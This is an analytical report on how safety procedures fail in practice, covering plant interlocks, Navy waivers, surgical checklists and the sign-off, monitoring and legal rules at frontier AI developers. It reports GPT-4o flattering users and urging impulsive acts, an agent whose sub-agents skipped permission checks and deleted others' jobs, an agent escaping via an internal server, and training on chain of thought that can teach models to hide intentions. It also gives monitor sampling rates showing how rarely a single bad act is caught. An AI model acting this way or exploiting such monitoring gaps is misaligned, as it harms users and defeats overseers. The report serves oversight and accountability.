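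A proper review would probably have prevented the explosion, since it would have found the valve problems, the draft procedure and the missing training while the tank was still empty. But it might not have been enough alone, because bypassing interlocks was an old habit at the plant, where supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in during start-ups. Investigators had recommended tighter control of bypasses after a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner. The Board also thought that proper handovers between shifts would most likely have prevented the accident. The interlock was a readiness gate run by a computer, so it could have stopped an operator from skipping a step during start-up, which a review finished a week earlier can't do. The operators bypassed it, which was in effect an unrecorded waiver.

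### Waivers in the US Navy

The US Navy recorded its waivers, but they still undermined its certification requirement. In the summer of 2017, two destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, killing 17 sailors. The Navy certified its crews in areas such as seamanship, and certifications expired unless crews renewed them. In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017) gave Congress figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In January 2015, 7% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, and more than two-thirds of those, or about a quarter of all the certifications, had expired at least five months earlier.

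According to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017), further GAO documents showed that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten. The Navy objected to these findings.

The lapses followed from the schedule. The Navy planned for ships based in the United States to spend 26% of their time training. It planned for ships based in Japan to spend 67% of their time deployed, 33% in maintenance and none in training, so their crews trained when they could. The GAO had recommended a sustainable schedule in 2015. The Defense Department agreed and reported that it had drawn one up, but Pendleton found in August 2017 that officials were still reviewing the schedule for the ships in Japan.

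Ships that did not meet requirements could still sail under a waiver called a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later 2019* (2019) acknowledges that many ships at sea were operating under these plans, without the equipment and training that Navy instructions required. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reports that maintenance waivers were increasing.

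Any one of these waivers might have been sensible, since a crew whose certification ran out last week can still steer the ship. But once waivers are easy to get, nobody has to make room in the schedule for training, and the next certification lapses too. Voyages without accidents can also make waivers seem safer than they are. Suppose each voyage under a waiver carries a 1% chance of a serious accident. The chance of 20 such voyages without one is 0.99²⁰, about 82%, so most officers who approve 20 waivers will see nothing go wrong. They will probably approve the next one more readily, although the risk hasn't changed.

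A strategic review for the U.S. Navy concluded that prolonged departure from accepted standards had become "normalized and subsequently institutionalized". In October 2017 the Navy cancelled all the plans and rebuilt its process for certifying ships.

The GAO's figures show that more than a third of the certifications were out of date, so the Navy could not have been using them to decide which ships were fit to sail. The figures do not prove that expired certifications caused the collisions, because a crew's certification status does not determine whether it will make a fatal mistake.

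### Who approves a model at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI divides the decision among three groups. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* adds that company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases. When OpenAI made the committee independent, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that it can delay a launch over safety concerns.

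On paper this is better than Bayer's arrangement, because an outsider can find out who had to decide. Its weak points are independence and timing. The leaders who approve a launch also answer for the company's growth, and the committee depends on them for its briefings. The committee also might not learn of a test run, such as the one in June 2026, from briefings on major releases.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible breaches. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, authorised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings.

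An outside reviewer chosen with the Trust's approval is more independent than a committee of the company's own executives. But the power to request a review of a report is different from the power to withhold sign-off. A board member or inspector should ask who signs the approval for a particular model, and whether the outside review finishes before that person decides.

These arrangements mainly cover what the model can do and what protections surround it. They address staff readiness less directly, through the drills and incident exercises that earlier versions of both companies' policies called for. Those provisions are weaker than the chemical-plant rule, which bars work from starting until every operator has completed training.

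A safeguard such as round-the-clock monitoring depends on people, so a careful reviewer at either company might well ask whether the night shift knows how to respond. Internal checklists may already include this question. An outsider judging readiness should ask to see the question in writing, along with the coverage or drill result that would delay a launch.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

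An update to ChatGPT in 2025 shows how a gate can fail even when people carry out the tests. On 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

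The update had done well in *offline evaluations*, which test a model before release, and in *A/B tests*, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. Some expert testers had found the model slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style but had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the A/B results were good.

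That decision is easy to understand, because "slightly off" is vague and a few testers' impressions can look weak beside the reactions of many users. But the A/B tests were a poor way to detect this fault, because people often like being agreed with. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. The company said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the training and the tests shared a bias.

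For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Because users enjoy the flattery, sycophantic updates pass the A/B test 95% of the time, while sound ones pass 80% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose that expert testers complain about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, whatever the A/B result. If an update passes and the testers complain, the chance that it is sycophantic is about 44%. On these numbers, the complaint is much more informative than the pass, even though it comes from fewer people and isn't backed by statistics.

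The testers carried out the pre-launch check with incomplete instructions. They still noticed something, but they could only report an impression that the model seemed "off", and no rule required an expert's unexplained concern to stop a launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as launch-blocking, like other safety risks, and admitted that its testing of general behaviour had been less robust. This is a real change to the check, but how well it works depends on who decides whether such an impression counts as a problem.

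OpenAI could at least reverse its mistake within days. A company can reasonably use a less strict sign-off when it can withdraw a change quickly and the harm in the meantime is small. It can't undo a break-in at another company, so it needs a stricter sign-off for a training run whose agents might attack outside computers.

### A gate for the night-time stop rule

The hypothetical AI company from earlier sections wants its on-call engineers to pause a training run within ten minutes if the model contacts an unapproved machine. The instruction takes effect at 06:00 on Monday 2 November, the day the run starts. On the Friday before, someone has to say whether the staff are ready. The table lists the conditions for readiness and the evidence for each.

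| Condition | What the signer looks at |
|---|---|
| Operators have the current instruction | The issued version, and a search for old copies on the shared drive |
| Every shift has trained people | The roster for the first two weeks, matched by name to training in this version |
| They can stop a run in time | Times from recent drills, including one at night, all within ten minutes |
| The control works for them | A practice run that each person on the roster has stopped from her own laptop |
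| They have the authority | The research lead's written agreement that engineers may pause the run without asking |

Each item is something the signer can see for herself. An item like "Staff have been briefed" would be easier to sign, but she would learn almost nothing from it.

The signer should not report to whoever is responsible for the launch date, and her bonus should not depend on that date. She still has to understand the work well enough to tell a good drill from a staged one, so somebody from another engineering team may do better than an outside auditor. An on-call engineer should go through the evidence with her, as California requires of chemical plants. If a condition is unmet, she refuses to sign, and she doesn't have to prove that an accident would follow. Bayer's team recorded that technical support was inadequate, but nothing in the process required a refusal.

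Sign-off also needs an expiry date, because people forget skills and systems change. It might be valid for 30 days, or until someone changes the model, the stop control or the instruction, whichever comes first. A training run can last for months, so the signer will have to renew her approval while it is under way. She should start the renewal a week before the old approval expires. If she starts on the last day, refusing means stopping an expensive run at a few hours' notice, so she will be under great pressure to sign.

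The company will sometimes need waivers, such as when a trainer is ill or an engineer's new laptop arrives late. An executive senior to both the signer and the launch manager should grant them in writing, with an interim restriction and an end date no more than seven days away. Nobody should be able to waive the same condition twice in a row, since repeated waivers could have turned a temporary exception into a ship's normal way of operating. The company should never waive the requirements for a working stop control and at least one trained person on every shift, because nobody can stop the run if either is missing.

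The company also has to limit the total number of waivers, because they can be rare for each condition but common overall. If a gate has ten conditions and executives waive each one in a tenth of launches, independently of the others, 65% of launches (1 − 0.9¹⁰) go ahead with at least one waiver. The board should therefore see how many launches had a waiver, as well as how often executives waived each condition.

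All of this can turn into paperwork. The team filled in Bayer's eight-page checklist while a valve was missing. Forms take time from people who are busy preparing for a launch, and a long form encourages them to answer "yes" and move on. A signature can even do harm if the engineers relax because a manager approved the work, while the manager signed because the engineers seemed confident. Adding questions or signatures after each accident makes these problems worse.

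The remedy is to have the signer physically check some of the answers. At Bayer, someone who walked along the solvent line could have seen that a valve was missing, and someone who asked an operator to set the solvent mixture on the new system would have learned that he was guessing. The signer doesn't have to check everything. Suppose a checklist has 40 answers, and four of the "yes" answers are wrong. If she checks five answers at random, she has a 43% chance of finding at least one error, or 70% if she checks ten. One wrong answer should be enough to send the whole list back. The team mustn't know beforehand which answers she will pick, and the company should drop any question that nobody could check.

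Checking takes hours, and a company with frequent releases may not want to do it for every small update. It can keep the full sign-off for changes that bring a new danger or a new instruction. It can also test the sign-off by putting an untrained engineer's name on a practice roster and seeing whether the signer notices.

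## Checking what people do against what the records say

After sign-off, managers learn about daily practice mainly from records that operators fill in themselves. A tick, like a read-and-sign click, is weak evidence that a step was done. The operator may have ticked the box in advance, from memory at the end of the shift, or because the software required it. Operators also have a reason to tick boxes falsely, because managers tend to phone about an empty box and usually don't follow up on a false tick.

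The best evidence on how far practice can differ from what the forms record comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths, collected the forms and observed operations in person.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut (the *time-out*) and before the patient leaves the room (the *sign-out*). The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a sponge count.

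Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tried the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

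No hospitals went without the checklist for comparison, so the results would have included the effect of anything else that improved during that year. Staff also knew that researchers were collecting data. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to only 57%.

Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate fell from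 3.86% to 3.82%.

### What observers saw in the operating theatre

The Ontario researchers had the hospitals' own figures for checklist use, and other studies show that such figures can greatly overstate what surgical teams do. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist for use before the first cut. The observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and teams completed an average of 4.

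In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres*, Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in English hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of them but the sign-out in only 9%. When teams attempted the time-out, they communicated all the required information only 55% of the time, and somebody was missing from the room in nearly a quarter of cases.

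Forms can still carry some information. In a Dutch hospital, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that deaths fell after the checklist was introduced, mainly among patients whose checklists were complete. Those patients' odds of dying were less than half those of patients treated before the checklist, while patients with partly completed checklists did no better than the earlier patients. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but a team rushing to save a bleeding patient has less time for paperwork, and that patient is also more likely to die. Complete checklists may therefore partly reflect calmer operations.

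### Why Ontario's death rate barely moved

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the most likely reason was that teams were not really using the checklist. The observation studies make this plausible, although none took place in Ontario.

If poor use explains the whole gap between Ontario and the eight hospitals, we can estimate how rarely Ontario's teams used the checklist properly. In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. Ontario's results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall of up to about 20% in deaths and 10% in complications. If the checklist works as well as the eight hospitals suggested when teams use it properly, and does nothing when they merely tick it, then Ontario's teams used it properly in at most about 43% of operations, going by deaths (20 ÷ 47), or 28%, going by complications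 (10 ÷ 36). They would have had to do considerably worse than teams in the English theatres, who communicated everything at the time-out in 48% of all operations.

Short follow-up could account for some of it, since three months is little time for a surgeon to get used to being questioned by a nurse. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a voluntary programme in South Carolina with 12 steps for introducing the checklist. At the 14 hospitals that finished, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the state's other 44 hospitals, they went from 3.50% to 3.71%. The difference between the two trends was 22%. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and complete it are probably improving other things too, so the checklist may not explain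 the whole difference.

Ontario's low death rate is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the study was large enough to detect a 47% fall easily. Such a fall would have left about 400 deaths in the later period, but there were about 690. The low rate could explain the result only if Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of the steps on the checklist, leaving fewer deaths for it to prevent. The 2009 results give some support to this, because the death rate at the four richer hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

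The original estimate was probably also too high, because it came from a before-and-after study in eight hospitals that had agreed to take part, a design that tends to overstate the benefit of a new method. The checklist does seem to have some effect, though. In a Norwegian trial (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), surgical units started using it in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. The most plausible explanation for the Ontario results is that the checklist had a real but smaller benefit, much of which was lost because teams completed it without giving the checks proper attention. The hospitals' near-perfect compliance figures can't show how much was lost, so an organisation has good reason to collect some other kind of evidence.

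### Ways to look, and what each one misses

Direct observation catches things no form would, such as a surgeon who leaves during the time-out. But watching one team takes up a trained person's whole shift, and people behave better when watched. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured this effect with electronic dispensers at a Canadian hospital and found that staff cleaned their hands roughly three times as often when an auditor was in view. Observation is also a poor way to study rare events, since an observer could sit beside a company's on-call engineer for a month and never see a real alert.

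An unannounced test stages an event that staff rarely face. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners presumably had training records. Such a test shows whether people can and do respond, but not why they fail, and it damages goodwill if staff feel that managers are trying to trap them.

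Reviewing a sample of finished work takes less effort and need not disturb anyone, but the sample may be too small. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's blog post, describes how Anthropic uses one model to check its internal traffic for misbehaviour by other models. For one broad category of traffic in which models use tools, the checker reads 0.2% of exchanges, so a single bad exchange has a 1-in-500 chance of being in the sample. A model would have to misbehave about 350 times for an even chance that the sample includes at least one instance, and about 1,500 times for a 95% chance. Sampling at this rate may be enough to find a habit, but it will nearly always miss a single serious act. A company can improve the odds by sampling risky work more heavily, as Anthropic does with some coding agents, at a rate of 25%.

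Interviews are the best way to learn why people depart from a procedure, and operators will often admit to a shortcut if the person asking can't punish them. Nurses in the English study of safety alerts told researchers they still used a banned test for feeding tubes. But people forget, or describe the job as they think it should be done, so asking "What happened the last time this alert went off?" is more useful than asking "Do you follow the procedure?"

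An outside auditor may notice what insiders have stopped seeing, but she is only there for a short time. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) looked at what happened when inspectors arrived unannounced at American hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted in the week of an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the weeks on either side, and the gap was wider at major teaching hospitals. The difference is small, but it suggests that inspectors may see a hospital on a slightly better week than usual. Time is another limit. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.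 (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

For the on-call engineers, the useful combination of checks that takes the least work is probably to compare the time of every real page with the time the run stopped, interview whoever was on duty if the times don't match, and hold an occasional surprise drill.

### When the shortcut works

People can depart from a procedure through a one-off mistake or through *drift*, in which practice gradually moves away from it and stays there because the shortcut saves time and nothing goes wrong.

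On 31 May 2014, a private jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. Moving the controls through their full range before take-off would have revealed this at once. The NTSB reviewed recorded data from the crew's previous 175 take-offs and found that they had done the full check before only two. The lock was off on the other 173 flights, so the pilots had no reason to change what they did.

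Other crews also skipped some or all of the flight-control check. At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association (2016) examined nearly 144,000 flights by business aircraft and found that pilots had done only part of the check before about 16% of them and none of it before 2%. The figures came from sensors that recorded how far the controls had moved, and nobody could have learned them from paper checklists.

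Drift can be especially dangerous where one group relies on another to follow the written rule. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the shootdown partly to "practical drift". The helicopter crews had long flown in the zone using the wrong identification code, which caused no trouble until fighter pilots checked for the right one.

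But people also take shortcuts because the procedure is bad. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals where nurses had to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it. They found 15 kinds of workaround, such as keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside, and 31 causes, including unreadable wristbands, failing scanners and flat batteries. The workarounds were dangerous because a nurse who scans a spare barcode can give the drug to the wrong patient. Retraining nurses would not have fixed the wristbands or the equipment.

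One way to tell the difference is to have a good operator follow the procedure exactly as written for an ordinary shift. If she can't finish her work, the procedure or the equipment needs to change. Another is to identify the hazard the skipped step guards against, create it in a drill, and let people use their shortcut.

Suppose the AI company's stop rule produces 40 alerts a month, and 38 of them come from a backup server that somebody forgot to put on the approved list. The engineers start checking the machine's name and no longer pause the run when it is the backup server. They are right that the server is not a danger, and the company should correct the list. A few months later, they let through any machine with an internal-looking name. This saves more time and seems to work equally well, but it would also let through an agent that was using one of the company's own servers as a way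 out, which is how OpenAI's incident began. In a drill, the organiser could start the harmless script from an internal machine and see who pauses the run.

Someone has to write down the answer, whatever it is. If managers tolerate a sensible shortcut without recording it, new staff learn that some written rules are optional but can't tell which ones.

### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's models run with classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with these protections in May 2025. Its first Risk Report under the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, rated the risk in this area as very low.

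From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that someone seeking biological weapons could probably have been hired by a vendor.

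The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of requests that the classifiers would have flagged. The log would therefore have shown no flagged requests from contractors, just as it would for a perfectly safe platform. The February report did not consider these platforms a source of risk, so the people who wrote it had no particular reason to look.

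Neither The Next Web nor rud.is explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed that route within a day of hearing about it, but had not noticed it during the several weeks it was open.

To check whether anyone had misused the unfiltered models, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read what people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke harmful answers on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

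This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming, since Anthropic says a malicious applicant could have used a red-teaming job to get in. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, a clean result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take long, repeated conversations, and most of these were short. The company has nonetheless changed its rating for February from very low to low, and says it now thinks other similar gaps are more likely.

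A routine test could have found this problem quickly. Once a day, a script sends a harmless message that the classifier should recognise through every route people use to reach the model. Someone then checks that the classifier blocked the message and that the log recorded it. The contractors' platform would have failed on the first day if it had been on the list of routes. Making that list is harder than running the test, and network traffic is a better source for it than memory.

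The same report describes an incident that Anthropic noticed only because of the damage. As rud.is recounts it, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

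Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, describes another departure from plan in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Training that rewards or penalises this reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions, and Anthropic did it by accident more than once. Anyone who checks only the plan would miss these accidents just as they would miss drift, though in this case nobody seems to have chosen a shortcut.

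Other developers may have similar gaps that they haven't found or haven't published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing much that it didn't have to, and says he had expected mistakes at least as bad. An outsider who ranked companies by the number of failures they disclosed would place Anthropic below a company that never checked for any.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

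On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access".

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR may also test OpenAI's monitoring, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the two were still discussing the scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the alignment tests OpenAI runs on trained models. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to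 benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

All four evaluators are mainly examining models and the technical tools around them. None of the published terms mention watching staff respond to an alert, or checking whether they follow OpenAI's 30-minute rule on a Sunday night. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi complains more broadly that nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest thing to such a check is a second assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, which would include how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. Apollo will also see records of how staff intervened in training. Either the assessment or these records could provide evidence of how staff behave, but only as a by-product.

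The terms would also make it hard to learn much by talking to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where an engineer would be most likely to mention that everyone ignores a certain alarm.

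Staff may be reluctant to talk. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have heard about the firings will probably be more careful in interviews.

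OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Infobae adds that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Companies have real secrets to protect, and these are OpenAI's first agreements of this kind. The restrictions also matter less for testing a model than they would for studying how people behave, because employees may fear losing their jobs.

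Anthropic made a broader arrangement a month earlier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, to examine its safety practices as well as its models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. An assessor on those terms could reasonably ask for the paging log from any week it chose, then find the engineer who was on duty for any alert that didn't lead to a pause in time.

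## What law and company policy require of AI developers

An assessor with that kind of access might find that an alert went two hours without anyone pausing the run. The law and the company's own published policy would determine whether the company had broken a rule. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules for the largest AI developers. These rules mostly cover whether developers must put a safety procedure in writing, when they must make changes to it public and, to some extent, who checks. They do much less to ensure that the people on call have learned the procedure.

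### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides.

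The duty to comply makes this more than a disclosure law, because the state can hold a company to the promises in its own framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, puts the maximum penalty for breaking those promises at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also unclear what counts as a violation.

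The framework must describe in writing how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A paragraph about an incident plan would probably meet this requirement, but it wouldn't give an engineer enough detail to act on.

Kodama and Chen's account of SB 53 includes no duty to train the people who respond. The closest provision in the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the framework to cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A court might interpret this as requiring training, since a company has hardly implemented a process that its staff don't know, but a company might equally be able to comply by setting up a committee.

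California's law lets companies decide how people learn to stop a run, but it is more specific about telling staff of their right to report a danger. Companies must give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk clear notice of their whistleblower protections. One permitted method is a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

California's law gives a developer 30 days after a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. Aviation requires 28 days' notice before a change because the notice is for the pilots who must act on it, whereas California's is for the public. But California's deadline gives operators no advance notice. A developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model.

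The state has few ways of finding out whether staff follow the framework, so enforcement depends on the company reporting itself or an employee speaking up. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also give staff who work on risk an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and breaches, and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The attorney general, who has already sued OpenAI, can seek the penalties.

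The deadlines for reporting incidents may give developers more reason to train staff than the framework does. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It can't meet either deadline if the person who sees the incident doesn't recognise it or doesn't know whom to tell. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't heard of the agents' message board about five weeks after a team first noticed it. The message board may or may not have met the law's definition of an incident, but a reportable event passed on that slowly would have missed the 15-day deadline by almost three weeks, if the period starts when the first employee notices the event.

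### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline affects people on call more than the framework requirement does. If an engineer notices a possible incident at 10 p.m. on Friday and waits to raise it at a 10 a.m. meeting on Monday, 60 of the 72 hours will have passed before anyone senior hears about it. A company that could meet California's deadline with a weekly review will need weekend staff who know what must be reported in New York.

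Illinois' SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. How much they help procedures reach staff will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who compares a framework with an incident plan may find that the two documents agree, but to learn whether staff can follow either one, she would need drill times and rosters, or would have to page someone and wait for a response. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 averaged five weeks apart, and at that pace a developer would release about eleven more models before 2028.

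### What binds in the European code

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its safety requirements cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. The code of practice is voluntary and explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

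Signatories of the code commit to keep a written framework, to define who is responsible for overseeing and managing risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also commit to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists indicators of such a culture, but only as examples. One is that leaders communicate the framework clearly to staff. Another is that anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework and know where to raise a concern.

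The survey is the closest these rules come to measuring uptake, and it is a better measure than attendance because it covers what people know. But it is only an example, so a company that never runs one has not necessarily broken its commitment. It also covers the framework, which is closer to doctrine than to procedure. An engineer could explain the company's capability thresholds well and still not have permission to use the stop control.

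The code is stricter than California's law about changes. Signatories must send the AI Office an updated framework, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming the update. This deadline is for informing the regulator, not the operators. Signatories must also assess the framework at least once a year and include in the assessment any cases where they failed to follow it, with the reasons. To do this properly, a company would have to check its paging logs.

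Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. Their reports must analyse the root cause. If an incident happened because nobody on the night shift knew the procedure, an honest report would have to include that, but this requirement applies only after an incident.

### A guide to the law for the people it binds

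Few engineers will read a statute, and one who notices an incident may have only a day to find out what the law requires. Kodama and Chen's guide, which METR published on 29 January 2026, summarizes the main Californian and European duties in a few pages. Its tables list the deadline for each type of incident. It also covers how to contact the European AI Office and where to find a lawyer, and its footnotes quote the legal text.

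METR's guide gives triggers and time limits but doesn't assign roles. The duties fall on "the developer", and METR can't know who at each company should carry them out. A company would have to add job titles, phone numbers and its own stop procedure before an engineer could use the guide at night.

The guide also contains errors like those English hospitals made when they rewrote safety alerts as local policy. It says developers report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and its table gives a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to the guide's own footnote, the statute requires developers to send those urgent reports to an appropriate authority, such as the police. An employee who relied on the table might contact the wrong office in an emergency. The guide also says every frontier developer must provide an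 anonymous reporting channel, although the footnote limits this duty to large ones, and it describes several of the European code's indicators of a healthy culture as requirements.

These errors are small, and the document is useful. It includes a warning that it does not replace the official text, and a careful reader could catch two of the errors by using the footnotes. A company making its own version could ask a lawyer to check each line against the statute, then ask an engineer what she would do in three hypothetical incidents.

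The guide will also need updating. It doesn't discuss New York's RAISE Act separately because the law is so similar to California's. From January, a reader who remembers only California's 15-day deadline will have the wrong one for New York.

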